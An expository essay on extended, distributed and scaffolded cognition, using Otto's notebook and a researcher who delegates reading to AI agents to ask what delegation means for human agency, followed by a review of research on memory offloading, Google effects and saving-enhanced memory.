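# Extended and distributed cognition with delegated AI agents, and what it means for human agency

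## What extended and distributed cognition mean

Extended cognition and distributed cognition are two ways of describing thought that relies on things outside the head. Extended cognition is the claim that such things, such as a notebook, can literally be part of a person's thinking. Distributed cognition is the study of a group of people and their tools as one system that carries out cognitive work. Philosophers and cognitive scientists developed both ideas in the 1990s, mostly with paper, instruments and other people in mind. Since then, people have begun to hand reading, calculation and inference to AI agents, AI systems that receive a goal and choose several of the steps towards it. How well the older ideas fit these systems is an open question.

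Suppose a researcher has a million hospital incident reports and wants to know why so much goes wrong at night. Reading them all would take one person about eight years, at a minute per report and forty hours a week. Instead, ten AI agents each read a hundred thousand reports and send back a page of findings. An AI assistant keeps notes on the researcher's decisions, the working definitions, and the results of earlier searches. The researcher reads the ten pages, asks the assistant for two old notes, and concludes that most night-time incidents follow a handover between shifts.

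In one sense the researcher found that out, since nobody else drew the conclusion. But the agents did nearly all of the reading, and whatever they left out of their ten pages could not affect the result.

### Tetris and Otto

The claim that things outside a person can be parts of their mind became famous mostly through two examples that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers published in 1998. Clark retells both in *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics.

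In the computer game Tetris, shapes fall down the screen and the player has to rotate them to fit the gaps below. A player can imagine the shape rotated, or press a button that rotates it on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that using the button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select it, while rotating the shape mentally takes about 1,000. They also had evidence that players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then add a future player with an implant that rotates the image as fast as the button does, when the player thinks the command. In his retelling, Clark adds a Martian whose species has the same machinery from birth. He thinks nobody would hesitate to call the Martian's rotation mental. Yet the Martian's organ, the implant and the button all perform the same computation, and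 the button differs from the other two mainly because it is outside the skull.

Clark and Chalmers drew the parity principle from such cases, and Clark calls it a rule of thumb. It holds that a process in the outside world that helps with some task is part of the thinking, for as long as it plays that role, if we would accept it as such without hesitation were it going on inside a head. Clark does grant that the cases differ in portability, which he thinks matters more than the boundary of skin and skull. The button works only at the console, whereas an implant goes wherever its owner goes.

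The other example deals with that difference, and it also moves from a process that lasts under a second to a belief, which is more central. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has a mild form of Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, because most beliefs sit in memory unused. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto, because the notebook entry does for him what the stored memory does for her. On their view, he had the belief before he opened the notebook, and part of it was on paper.

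Clark and Chalmers accept the odd consequence that two people with identical brains can hold different beliefs. If a second Otto, identical to the first from the skin inwards, had once written 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, he would believe that the museum is there and walk to the wrong place.

Clark and Chalmers limit their claim by allowing that consciousness may stay entirely inside the head and by requiring an aid to be available, easy to access and trusted. Many everyday aids don't meet these conditions. Critics dispute both the conditions and the analogy with Inga. In the night-shift example, the assistant's notes look much like Otto's notebook, at least if the researcher made the decisions recorded there and now relies on them without question. The ten reports look less like it, because their contents were new to the researcher when they arrived.

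### The system as the unit of study

Cognitive science had explained a person's thinking by working out how the person represents information and how those representations change, combine and move about. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist turned cognitive scientist, applied the same approach to an airliner's cockpit, treating the pilots and instruments as one system. One advantage is that researchers can see many of the system's representations, on dials and cards, while they can only infer the ones in a pilot's head. Hutchins also made the stronger claim that such a system can have cognitive properties that cannot be reduced to those of its members.

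A line of people waiting at a service counter is a simpler example. The line preserves the order of arrival, so anyone who looks can tell who is next and roughly how long the wait will be, though nobody has memorised who came before whom. When someone walks away, the record of that person's place is lost. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) treats this as remembering and forgetting by a cooperative public practice. It makes more sense to ask how the arrangement gets the job done than whose mind the line belongs to.

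According to Hutchins, extended cognition is one kind of cognition, in which thinking reaches beyond the body from a centre, the person. Distributed cognition is a way of looking at all cognition, including that of a single brain, seen as a vast number of interacting neurons. It does not assume a centre. Investigators must determine whether a particular system has one, and their evidence is where information flows most densely. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh set the limits of a cognitive process by the functional relations among its elements, wherever those elements are. So an agent running in a distant data centre is part of the night-shift system if its findings reach the researcher, while a folder of unread reports on the researcher's own desk is not.

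Hutchins acknowledges that the distributed perspective, being this general, makes no empirical claim that an experiment could confirm or refute. Someone who calls the researcher and the ten agents a distributed cognitive system has chosen a unit of study but has not yet discovered anything about it. The discoveries come from tracing how information moves through the system. Suppose a faulty pump appears in three records of every batch. Each agent might leave it out as too rare to mention, and thirty cases would be lost although no agent made a gross error. Asking where the researcher's mind ends would probably not reveal this loss.

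### Support without membership

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, compares extended cognition with a more cautious view, which he calls embedded cognition. On the embedded view, thinking depends very heavily, and in unexpected ways, on outside props and the structure of the surroundings, but the thinker still ends where the organism ends. He gives the example of a person who wants to speak to a friend in a room where nothing else is alive. The person's brain could maintain a detailed model of everything in the room and search it for a match with a stored picture of the friend, but glancing around for signs of life takes much less effort. The room makes the task easier because nothing else in it is alive, but it does not become part of the person's mind.

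This position, on which outside resources support thinking but are not parts of it, is also called scaffolded cognition. Some who prefer the word "scaffolded" treat extended minds as an extreme case of scaffolding rather than rejecting the extended view. Rupert treats the two views as competitors because both are meant to explain the same facts. He argues that if extended cognition explains nothing more, we should keep the view that changes less about how we already understand cognition. On the scaffolded view, the notes and the ten reports were very useful aids, but all of the researcher's thinking took place in the researcher.

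*Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moral difference between the scaffolded and extended views. If someone rips the page with the museum's address out of Otto's notebook, on the scaffolded view they have damaged a useful possession. On the extended view, they could have infringed his right to mental integrity, much as tampering with Inga's brain would infringe hers.

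Whichever view is right, a neutral term for the behaviour is cognitive offloading, which means using an action or an outside resource to reduce the mental work that a task demands. Long multiplication on paper is an example. *Extended active inference* (Constant, Clark and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two things that the term often covers. A person who sticks a note on the front door as a reminder to buy milk makes one task easier. In the stronger case, which the paper calls "uploading", a whole job moves out of individual memory into surroundings that everyone shares, as the storing of phone numbers has now that most people keep them in their phones.

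### AI agents and delegation

A calculator carries out the operation its user selects on the numbers its user types. A plain chatbot composes its own answer, but it produces only text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent also takes actions itself. In an example from *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an agent told to arrange an overseas holiday breaks the goal into parts, makes a plan and then carries out a long series of actions. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic defined agents as systems in which the language model, the text-producing program at the core, directs its own process and use of tools, a definition that *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reproduces.

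Usage is looser than that, and there is no agreed definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), who catalogued thirty products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, required autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, direct action through tools, and enough generality to handle vague instructions. In practice, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and write to a computer as well as read from it, among other things. *ASTELD* (2026) adds a memory that persists between sessions, and distinguishes agents from chatbots, which it says have neither tools nor such a memory. That distinction is too sharp for the products people use, since twelve of the thirty systems in the index are chat applications with tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) more plausibly treats autonomy as a matter of how someone has configured the system, not which tools it has.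 The same language model can be set up to answer one question or to work through a hundred thousand records.

Staufer and colleagues use verbs such as "choose" as shorthand for computational processes and do not attribute human-like intention to the software. In this sense, an agent chooses a step when its user did not specify the step and the system selected it while running.

Giving such a system a task is delegation, which involves more than dividing a job into parts. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating also means assigning authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. They exclude simple outsourcing that a subroutine could handle, so using a calculator would not count.

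Delegation begins with a goal, and its wording affects how much the agent has to decide. "Count the reports filed between ten at night and six in the morning that mention a handover" leaves the agent almost no choices, while "Find out why things go wrong at night" leaves it to decide what counts as a cause. The researcher may then plan the steps with the agent, approve them one at a time, or just watch. The agent may also delegate some steps to other agents, which makes it a user of those agents under the definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

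The last step is the report. Tasks differ in what Tomašev and colleagues call verifiability, the difficulty and cost of checking the outcome. Software can check a mathematical proof automatically, but open-ended research requires either a highly trusted delegate or expensive human labour. The researcher can confirm the count of handovers with a text search. To confirm that handovers *cause* the incidents, someone would have to go back to the records, which is the work the researcher delegated.

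The report also shifts power in a way that the formal arrangement hides. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an analysis of AI in management, borrows a distinction from economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. Our researcher has all the formal authority because they can reject any finding, but they can only reject findings that appear in the ten pages.

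### Three senses of human agency

Whether the arrangement leaves the researcher in charge depends on what "in charge" means, and the word "agency" covers at least three things. (None of them is what makes a piece of software an AI agent.)

Agency can mean acting on one's own intentions. Tesink and colleagues quote a similar definition of mental integrity, as the ability to form thoughts, judgements and intentions, to make plans and to carry them out without direct interference from outside. That definition arose from concerns about devices that act on the brain, but the idea applies more widely. The researcher wanted to study night-time incidents, then planned and ran the study without interference.

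Another is the feeling of being in control, which psychologists call the sense of agency. This feeling can differ from how much control a person actually has. A child with a toy steering wheel in the passenger seat may feel that she is driving, while a skilled typist may hardly notice choosing the keys.

Epistemic agency is a person's control over how they form, test and revise their beliefs. In *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, a theoretical paper about advanced school pupils, Umar (2026) explains why visible activity is poor evidence of epistemic agency. If a pupil writes many prompts, keeps up a long exchange and edits the result heavily, this shows some skill with the tool, but it does not show who framed the problem, who judged which evidence mattered, or who settled on the conclusion.

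In the night-shift study, feeling in control can differ from having control over what one comes to believe. A researcher who watches ten progress bars, pausing one agent and hurrying another, is acting on their own intention and probably feels strongly in control. But if the agents decided what counts as an incident and which cases to mention, the researcher had little control over the resulting belief. A colleague who wrote the definitions beforehand, went home while the agents ran, and checked two hundred of the original records against the reports the next morning would have felt much less in control overnight, but would have far more influence over what she ended up believing.

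## When an outside resource counts as part of a mind

Whether the assistant's notes could be part of the night-shift researcher's mind depends on whether Otto's notebook is part of his. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, make the case for the notebook in running prose. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address.
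2. What made this a belief was the job the stored information did for her. It was there when she needed it, and together with her wish to see the exhibition it would send her to 53rd Street.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook does the same job for Otto, in every respect that matters to whether someone believes something.
4. Whether the information is inside or outside the skin makes no difference by itself.
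5. So Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.
6. The entry is part of what his belief consists of, so part of his mind is outside his body.

Step 2 relies on functionalism, the view that something is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism can reject the argument at this step, but much of the dispute is about step 3.

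Clark reports that the most common reply is still that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and finds out the address by looking. He calls this the "Otto 2-step" and answers that nobody describes Inga that way. We don't say that she believed her memory held the address, consulted it, and so came to believe that the address was 53rd Street. She just uses her memory, and Otto is so used to the notebook that he just uses it too. We could add a belief about the notebook to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, but it wouldn't help explain any of it.

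Clark and Chalmers answer other differences between Otto and Inga by finding someone with an internal memory and the same handicap. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read in the dark, but Inga can't recall anything while she is asleep either. Reading is slow, but so is recall for Lucy, an invented character who still has beliefs even though her memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. Otto has to see the entry, but the robot in the *Terminator* films also sees its memories displayed in front of it. Each reply works for a single handicap, but together they don't show that someone with all of them at once, as Otto has, is still a clear case of belief.

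Clark and Chalmers say we ought to use the word "belief" in a way that covers Otto's case, because the wider notion would be more useful in explanation. They don't claim to be describing how people already use the word.

### The four conditions

Not every notebook would do. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

- Constant use: when the information would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook.
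- Easy access: he can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he reads there straight away.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers doubted the last condition, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. In a footnote, they add that both past endorsement and constant use seem to make belief depend partly on a person's history. They suggest one could avoid this by dropping past endorsement and treating constant use as a matter of how Otto is disposed to act now. Clark's later restatement keeps only the other three conditions. Whether to require past endorsement matters much more for an AI assistant that writes its own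 entries than for a notebook that Otto fills himself.

Clark uses those three conditions to exclude a book in his home library. He also excludes Google on a phone, because people don't automatically accept what a search returns. Other people usually don't meet the conditions either, but Clark and Chalmers allow exceptions, such as one partner in an unusually interdependent couple, or a waiter who keeps track of a regular's favourite meals. They also expect unclear cases. If I often say "I don't know" without opening my personal organiser, its contents count less clearly as my beliefs than if I always look first.

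Akagi (2009) defends a modest version of extended cognition but calls the conditions ad hoc, which seems fair. Clark and Chalmers drew them from the example rather than from a theory of belief, so it is hard to justify either counting or excluding an aid that only partly meets them.

### Connected to thinking, or part of it

Clark and Chalmers describe a person and an aid as a coupled system. The two act on each other and jointly steer behaviour, and removing the aid makes the person less capable, just as losing part of their brain would. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that coupling something to a thinker does not make it part of the thinking. People cannot reason without oxygen, but the oxygen in a room is not part of their reasoning. Rupert gives a similar warning in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*. A historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s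 to understand Germany's invasion of Poland fully, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

Clark replies that he never took the notebook to be a cognitive system on its own, just as a single neuron isn't one. In his view, it counts as part of Otto's mind because of what it does together with the rest of Otto. I think this is a good answer for steps 1 to 5, which depend on the entry's role and not on coupling as such.

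The last step is harder to defend, because Otto could have the belief without the notebook being part of it. Clark and Chalmers point to the second Otto, whose belief differs only because his notebook does. But as Rupert notes, outside things can help determine what a belief is about without being part of it.

Farkas (2019), in *Extended mental features*, reports Clark's view that the surroundings cause conscious experience but are probably not part of it. His test is whether an exact duplicate of someone's brain, created by accident somewhere else, would have the same experience. Farkas applies this test to the Tetris player. The duplicate would hallucinate the screen perfectly and could use the hallucination to judge whether a shape fits, so the real screen seems to be only a cause. She advises defenders of the extended mind to argue from Otto instead of Tetris.

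Adams and Aizawa also object that marks on paper have only derived content, which means they get their meaning from the people who use them. The word "museum", for example, refers to museums because English speakers use it that way. Adams and Aizawa hold that thoughts don't get their meaning from convention, and that whatever produces this underived meaning seems to exist only in brains.

Clark doubts that the distinction is clear and argues that it wouldn't matter even if it were. Someone working out a logic problem may picture two overlapping circles that stand for two groups of things. The overlap means "members of both" only by convention, yet picturing it is plainly part of the thinking. Clark also imagines Martians who store images of printed words in their brains and read them later, and he thinks we would count those images as part of their memory. Adams and Aizawa, as he quotes them,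 admit it is unclear how far every cognitive state must involve unborrowed meaning. Given that admission, the objection no longer excludes the notebook, though it would still exclude a system made up entirely of notebooks, which nobody has proposed.

### The cheaper explanation

Rupert uses research on memory to test the claim that a wider notion of belief would be more useful in explanation. In one type of experiment, people learn a list of married couples so that they can give the wife's name when they hear the husband's. The experimenter then says that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and people have to learn the new pairs. They learn these more slowly than the first list because the old pairs interfere, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. Someone who writes the new pairs in a notebook and reads out the answers should not have this trouble.

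People also remember material better when they connect it themselves, which is known as the generation effect. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower had one group read sentences such as "The cow chased the ball" to help them remember the pair "cow" and "ball", while another group made up their own sentences. The group that made up sentences remembered the pairs significantly better. Who wrote the sentences should make no difference to someone who can look up the pairs in a notebook.

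Rupert did not run the notebook versions, but his predictions are hard to doubt. He concludes that memory in the head and notes on paper are different kinds of thing for scientific purposes, and that a category covering both would explain very little. He prefers the scaffolded view because it covers the same facts and changes less.

Clark accepts that notebook entries don't merge and reorganise themselves as memories do, but he thinks what matters is that the information, once retrieved, guides reasoning and action in the same way. He adds that processes inside the head may differ from one another just as much, and that only research can show whether one science could cover both brains and notebooks. Geochemistry, for example, combines chemistry and geology even though the two fields use different methods.

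Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, thinks the memory experiments threaten only a misreading of the parity principle, on which the notebook has to behave like a human brain. To apply the principle correctly, we imagine the notebook's own process, with all its peculiarities, going on inside a head, and judge whether we would then count it as cognitive. But if the human brain doesn't set the standard, something else has to. Wheeler agrees with Adams and Aizawa that the extended view needs a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes any process cognitive wherever it happens, though he doesn't supply one in this paper. Clark would rather rely on our everyday sense of what counts as thinking, but Wheeler objects that this sense already places thinking inside the skin.

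The dispute is therefore about which differences matter, and Farkas gives one that is hard to dismiss as a detail. When Inga gives up a belief, many of her other beliefs adjust automatically, whereas when Otto deletes an entry, he has to find and correct the related ones himself. If the museum moves, he may cross out the address and still follow an old note to a café "opposite the museum, on 53rd Street". Adjusting to other beliefs is a large part of what beliefs do, so in this respect Otto's entries look more like records, though defenders of the extended mind can call this a fine-grained difference that leaves the overall role intact.

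### Where the mind would stop

If a notebook can hold some of a person's beliefs, it is hard to say which other resources can't. Philosophers call this problem cognitive bloat, and the usual example is the internet. Clark and Chalmers answer that the internet will probably fail several of their conditions, unless the person is unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them.

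Rupert replies with the example of a telephone operator who looks up numbers. Otto can always ring the operator, gets an answer easily and accepts it at once. If the first three conditions were enough, he would already believe the correct phone number of every listed person, including people he has never heard of. Requiring past endorsement avoids this absurd result, because Otto never considered those numbers. But conscious endorsement happens inside the person, so requiring it gives the head back the special status that the extended view was meant to remove.

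A defender can accept that status, because the claim was only that *some* parts of some mental states are outside the head. Rupert grants that this is consistent, but once inner consciousness has final authority, he sees less reason to call the notebook part of the mind rather than a tool the mind uses.

The philosopher William Lycan suggested to Rupert a weaker requirement, that the person must have caused the entries to exist. Rupert answers that someone can create an enormous database with one keystroke, for instance by having a search program compile it from the internet to their specifications. They would hardly believe all of its contents as soon as it was created. Creating a database this way is now ordinary, though the example was contrived in 2004.

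According to Akagi, Mark Sprevak goes further and argues that functionalism implies that anyone in a library believes the contents of its books, and that the owner of a graphing calculator knows integral calculus. Sprevak takes this as a reason to reject functionalism altogether. Akagi thinks Sprevak conflates the claim that a device can carry out part of someone's thinking with the claim that it can give its owner new beliefs. A calculator could do the first without the second. Brie Gertler separates the same two claims in Clark and Chalmers's argument, and considers the one about beliefs more contentious.

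The separation helps, but it has an awkward consequence for beliefs. If past endorsement isn't required, mostly a person's own caution keeps the internet from counting as part of their mind. Someone who accepts every search result unthinkingly would have more beliefs stored online than someone who checks them.

### The parity principle in reverse

*There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* attacks the parity principle itself.

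The paper reverses the parity principle. Under the reversed version, a process in the head isn't cognitive if we would unhesitatingly refuse to call it cognitive in the outside world. Nobody would ordinarily call a sentence stored on paper mental, so the address stored in Inga's memory isn't mental either until she thinks of it. The mind would then include only what a person is conscious of at the time.

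According to the paper, the two principles lead to equally surprising conclusions, since people ordinarily think both that the mind stays in the head and that stored beliefs are part of it. Anyone choosing between the principles must already have a view on whether minds can extend, so Clark and Chalmers assume what they set out to prove.

Clark and Chalmers anticipated the view that people believe only what they are conscious of at the time, which implies that Inga believes nothing during dreamless sleep. They call this view extreme, but say it may be the most consistent way to deny that Otto has the belief. They reply that it reduces the self to a bundle of passing conscious states, with nothing to connect them into one person over time.

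That is a reason to reject the reversed principle, and it doesn't presuppose that minds extend, so the charge of circularity is slightly overstated. But it doesn't give us a reason to accept the original principle. We can count Inga's stored information as beliefs and deny that Otto's notebook entries are beliefs, provided we can name a difference between them other than location. One candidate is the way Inga's beliefs adjust to one another.

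### Working differently from the brain

The arguments so far depend on how similar the notebook is to Inga's memory. John Sutton and Richard Menary have developed another defence, based on complementarity, that depends little on this similarity. They argue that outside resources are important because they work differently from the brain, and the combination can do what the brain could not do alone. A written list can be rearranged on the page and otherwise keeps its order for years, while memories blend, fade and change.

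Clark and Chalmers had already suggested that a child's brain develops around the aids available during learning and comes to complement them. They also describe language as complementing our inner states rather than mirroring them.

Seen this way, Rupert's experiments no longer count against the extended view. A written list of the remarried couples isn't subject to negative transfer, which is a good reason to make one. In a similar example from Clark, an experimenter manipulates a witness into misremembering the colour of a car in an accident. That trick would not change a written note of the colour, though others could.

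But someone who holds the scaffolded view can agree with all of this. On that view, paper can be useful because it differs from memory without being part of the mind, just as a ladder is useful because it differs from legs without being part of the body. Complementarity does explain better than parity why people rely on outside resources, and it gives researchers something to investigate, namely how the person and the resource make up for each other's weaknesses. But to show that the resource is part of the mind, defenders of complementarity need a further premise, for example that the two are so closely integrated that we can't explain what either does separately. That premise will be true in some cases and false in many others.

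### Extension as a limiting case

Kim Sterelny's *Minds* (2010) starts from niche construction, the process by which organisms alter their surroundings to suit themselves, as beavers do by building dams. Much human niche construction concerns information, as when people make tools for thinking and assemble other resources that support, or scaffold, intelligent action. *Is mind extended or scaffolded?* (Greenwood, 2015), a response to Sterelny, reports his claim that extended minds are limiting cases of this scaffolding and occupy one corner of a three-dimensional space. Sterelny considers niche construction the more helpful general framework.

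Resources differ along three dimensions. The first is trust, which depends on how reliable a resource is and how reliably a person can get at it. The second is individual fit, or how far the person and the resource have adapted to each other. The third is sharing, which ranges from a single user to a whole community. Otto's notebook is close to the extreme on all three: he trusts it, he has arranged it to suit himself, and nobody else uses it. A hospital's drug protocol may deserve more trust than any private notebook, but hundreds of people use it and few of them have shaped it to their habits, so it is important scaffolding but a poor candidate for part of anyone's mind.

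Sterelny and Clark have argued most directly about trust. In an earlier paper, Sterelny pointed out that notebooks and instruments are in a shared space where other people can sabotage them or use them to deceive, so we tend to guard against what comes in through the senses, while signals within the body need much less vetting. Clark thinks this supports his side. People often fail to notice large changes in a film clip when their attention is elsewhere, which he takes as evidence that the brain treats the visible scene as a dependable store of information. When someone's guard is down, information flows in from outside much as it flows within the body. If Otto became suspicious of his notebook, even wrongly, it would stop being part of his mind.

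Sterelny's scheme has the advantage of needing no cutoff for what counts as part of a mind. Two people can agree on where an aid falls on each dimension without settling whether aids at the extreme of every dimension should be called part of a mind.

### What depends on the answer

For many practical purposes, it doesn't matter who is right. Both sides expect Otto to walk to 53rd Street and his double to go to the wrong place. They agree that Otto would be in trouble without the notebook and should keep a copy. In the night-shift study, someone can determine whether the assistant's notes are accurate, whether the researcher can find them, and what happens to the project if they disappear, all without deciding where the mind ends. Farkas points out that both sides also credit the Tetris player with the same experience of the screen and disagree only about what it consists of.

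They do disagree about what Otto believes when the notebook is shut. Suppose a doctor has a patient's allergy in her notes and prescribes the drug without looking. If the notes meet the conditions, the extended view implies that she believed the patient was allergic and failed to act on it, while on the scaffolded view she failed to find out. The difference may matter less for blame than it seems to, because we can blame her for not checking in either case. (Her failure to look also suggests that she doesn't use the notes constantly enough for them to qualify.)

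On the extended view, an aid is part of someone's mind only if they accept what it says automatically, so a researcher who checks every note against the records keeps the notes outside their mind. On the scaffolded view, checking affects only how much the researcher should rely on the notes. Neither view makes checking a bad idea, and being part of a mind doesn't make a note accurate, as Otto's double shows.

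The views disagree most clearly about interference, such as tearing a page out of Otto's notebook, and this disagreement has consequences for the legal protection of such aids. Suppose a forger changes 53rd to 51st in the notebook overnight. On the scaffolded view, Otto is deceived when he reads the altered entry. On the extended view with past endorsement, he loses a true belief while he sleeps but doesn't gain a false one, because he never accepted the new address. On the extended view without that condition, a false belief replaces the true one while he sleeps.

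## How memory aids change what people remember and think they know

Otto keeps a notebook because his memory is failing, but most people who write things down or look them up online could have memorised at least some of them and chose not to. That choice affects what they remember, and psychologists can measure the effect whether or not a notebook counts as part of anyone's mind.

A traveller leaves her car at an airport and photographs the sign that shows the level and row. She has decided to store the location outside her head, but she still has to remember that the picture exists and that it is on her phone. Ten days later, seeing the car park reminds her of the picture (the cue). She scrolls through her holiday pictures until she finds the sign (retrieval) and walks to level 4 without questioning it (acceptance). Any of these steps can go wrong. She may never think of the picture, fail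 to find it among six hundred others, or find the one from her previous trip and trust it.

Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, two psychologists who reviewed the research on offloading in 2016, argue that people decide whether to store information externally based partly on how well they expect to remember it. These expectations can be wrong, so a traveller who doubts her memory may photograph the sign for her parking row even though she would have remembered it, while an overconfident one may walk off without a picture and forget the row.

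### Remembering who knows

People also rely on each other to remember things. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this "transactive memory", in which each member of a group remembers some things and also remembers who knows the rest. The Wilson Quarterly's *Internet hasn't so much diminished our memory as tweaked it* gives the example of a married couple in which the wife remembers everyone's Social Security number, the husband remembers when the cars need an oil change, and each knows to ask the other.

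When a wife relies on her husband to keep track of the cars' oil changes, she only has to remember to ask him. This takes much less effort than remembering the dates, but what she remembers is useless if she can no longer ask him, for example because they have separated.

### Saved or erased

In *Google effects on memory* (2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner applied this idea to computers. Participants typed trivia statements into a computer that they believed would either save or erase what they typed. They later recalled fewer of the statements they thought it had saved. People who expected to have access to information later were also better at recalling where to find it.

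The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that the study didn't involve the internet, and that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect. That is a fair objection to the title, but it makes the result more interesting for a general account of memory aids, because the effect would then come from storing information anywhere outside the head. Stone and Storm, in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, cite a similar finding by Linda Henkel, whose participants remembered fewer of the objects they had photographed than of those they had not, and remembered the photographed ones in less detail.

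The 2011 paper also has a reputation for failing to replicate, which is true of one of its four experiments. In that experiment, people answered a block of easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. They then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key for the colour. After hard questions, they were especially slow on words like "Google". The proposed explanation was that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet, so words related to it distract them from the colour.

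In 2018, a group of laboratories published replications of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), eight failed, and the effects averaged about half the size of the originals. The colour-naming experiment, repeated with 234 participants, was one of the failures.

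Sparrow objected to the replication's design. The replication team had asked the original authors for their materials, received none, and guessed at the missing details. They showed each word more than once, and they gave people a new six-digit number to remember once per block, whereas the original study gave one before every word. Sparrow also thought the computer words, which dated from 2006, were obsolete.

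Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, tried again with these complaints in mind. He used newer words such as "WLAN" and "Spotify", showed each one once, and gave a new number every time. His students tested 117 people in Germany, and he analysed the 89 aged 44 or under, a limit he had not planned in advance. After hard questions, people took an average of 821 milliseconds to name the colour of an internet word and 825 for any other word. After easy questions, the averages were 901 and 830, so any slowing from internet words came after the easy questions, whereas the predicted effect was for hard ones. By his calculation, the data were about five times more likely if the predicted effect did not exist than if it did.

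That leaves little reason to believe that hard questions automatically bring the internet to mind. But neither replication tested the paper's experiments on saved and erased statements. In a 2021 article, Schooler and Storm supported that part of the paper with a qualification, reporting that people remember saved information less well than deleted information if they think the saving is reliable.

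*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles with 30,889 participants and found a moderate effect overall. But the comparisons measured things as different as recall, brain activity and people's opinion of their own intelligence, and the effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. An effect of 4.38 would mean that two groups barely overlapped, which is hard to believe of anything to do with search engines. The meta-analysis also left out unpublished studies, which are more likely to have found no effect. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much someone will forget after saving a file.

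### Room for the next file

Forgetting what a computer has saved may be useful. Stone and Storm tested this in three experiments published in 2015. In the first, twenty students completed six rounds. Each round, they studied a file of ten common nouns for twenty seconds, then either saved it to a folder or closed it without saving. They studied a second file in the same way, counted backwards in threes for twenty seconds, and tried to recall the second list. If they had saved the first file, they could study it again before being tested on it.

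Participants recalled 43% of the second list after saving the first and 33% after closing the first without saving it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, Storm explains that people who know they can get the first list back stop trying to remember it and put that effort into the second. Stone and Storm compare this with older experiments on "directed forgetting", in which people told to forget one list learn the next one better.

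The second experiment tested whether saving helps only when people can rely on the store. All 48 students heard that saving sometimes fails. The experimenters locked the folder for half of them, so those students always got an error message when they tried to reopen a saved list. Students whose folder worked recalled 39% of the second list after saving and 30% after not saving. Those with the locked folder recalled 35% either way, evidently because they had noticed the problem and stopped relying on the computer.

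In the third experiment, with forty students, the first list had either eight words or two. Saving eight words raised recall of the second list from 30% to 44%. Saving two words made no difference (49% without saving, 48% with it), presumably because two words take little effort to remember. Stone and Storm conclude that people offload only when they feel the need to. That goes a little beyond the experiment, which shows when saving helps but not when people choose to save, because the experimenter made that choice.

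According to The Psychologist, the researchers suggested that saving a file might instead help by marking a boundary between the two lists, so that people confuse them less. This could explain the benefit in the first experiment, and perhaps the third, since two words leave little to confuse. It fits the second less well, because both groups went through the same saving procedure and only the group with a working folder benefited. Stone and Storm also acknowledge that they left recall of the first list out of their analysis, so these experiments don't show that students forgot what they had saved.

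*Saving-enhanced performance* (2019) extends the benefit of saving from learning word lists to other demanding tasks. Fellers and Storm (2024), in *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset of items are saved*, find it when people save only some of the items, and they note that writing a list down by hand works too. These findings give the night-shift researcher a reason to let the assistant keep the old definitions and search results. The attention this frees could go to the ten reports, provided the researcher can get the notes back.

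### Counting what one has looked up as known

That researcher might also come to overrate what they know unaided. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil tested this in nine experiments published in 2015. People who had just searched online for explanations rated themselves better at explaining things, even on subjects they had not looked up. Fisher describes this as an illusion in which people mistake information on the internet for their own knowledge.

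Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, compared people who searched the internet for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching. Across four experiments, the searchers rated their ability to explain higher. Because both groups had seen the same text, it is less likely that the searchers were more confident because they had learned more.

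The ratings alone don't show which group judged itself correctly. Fisher, Smiley and Grillo added a quiz in *Information without knowledge*. In five experiments, participants studied either by searching online or by receiving the same information directly. The searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident as the others that they had learned the material.

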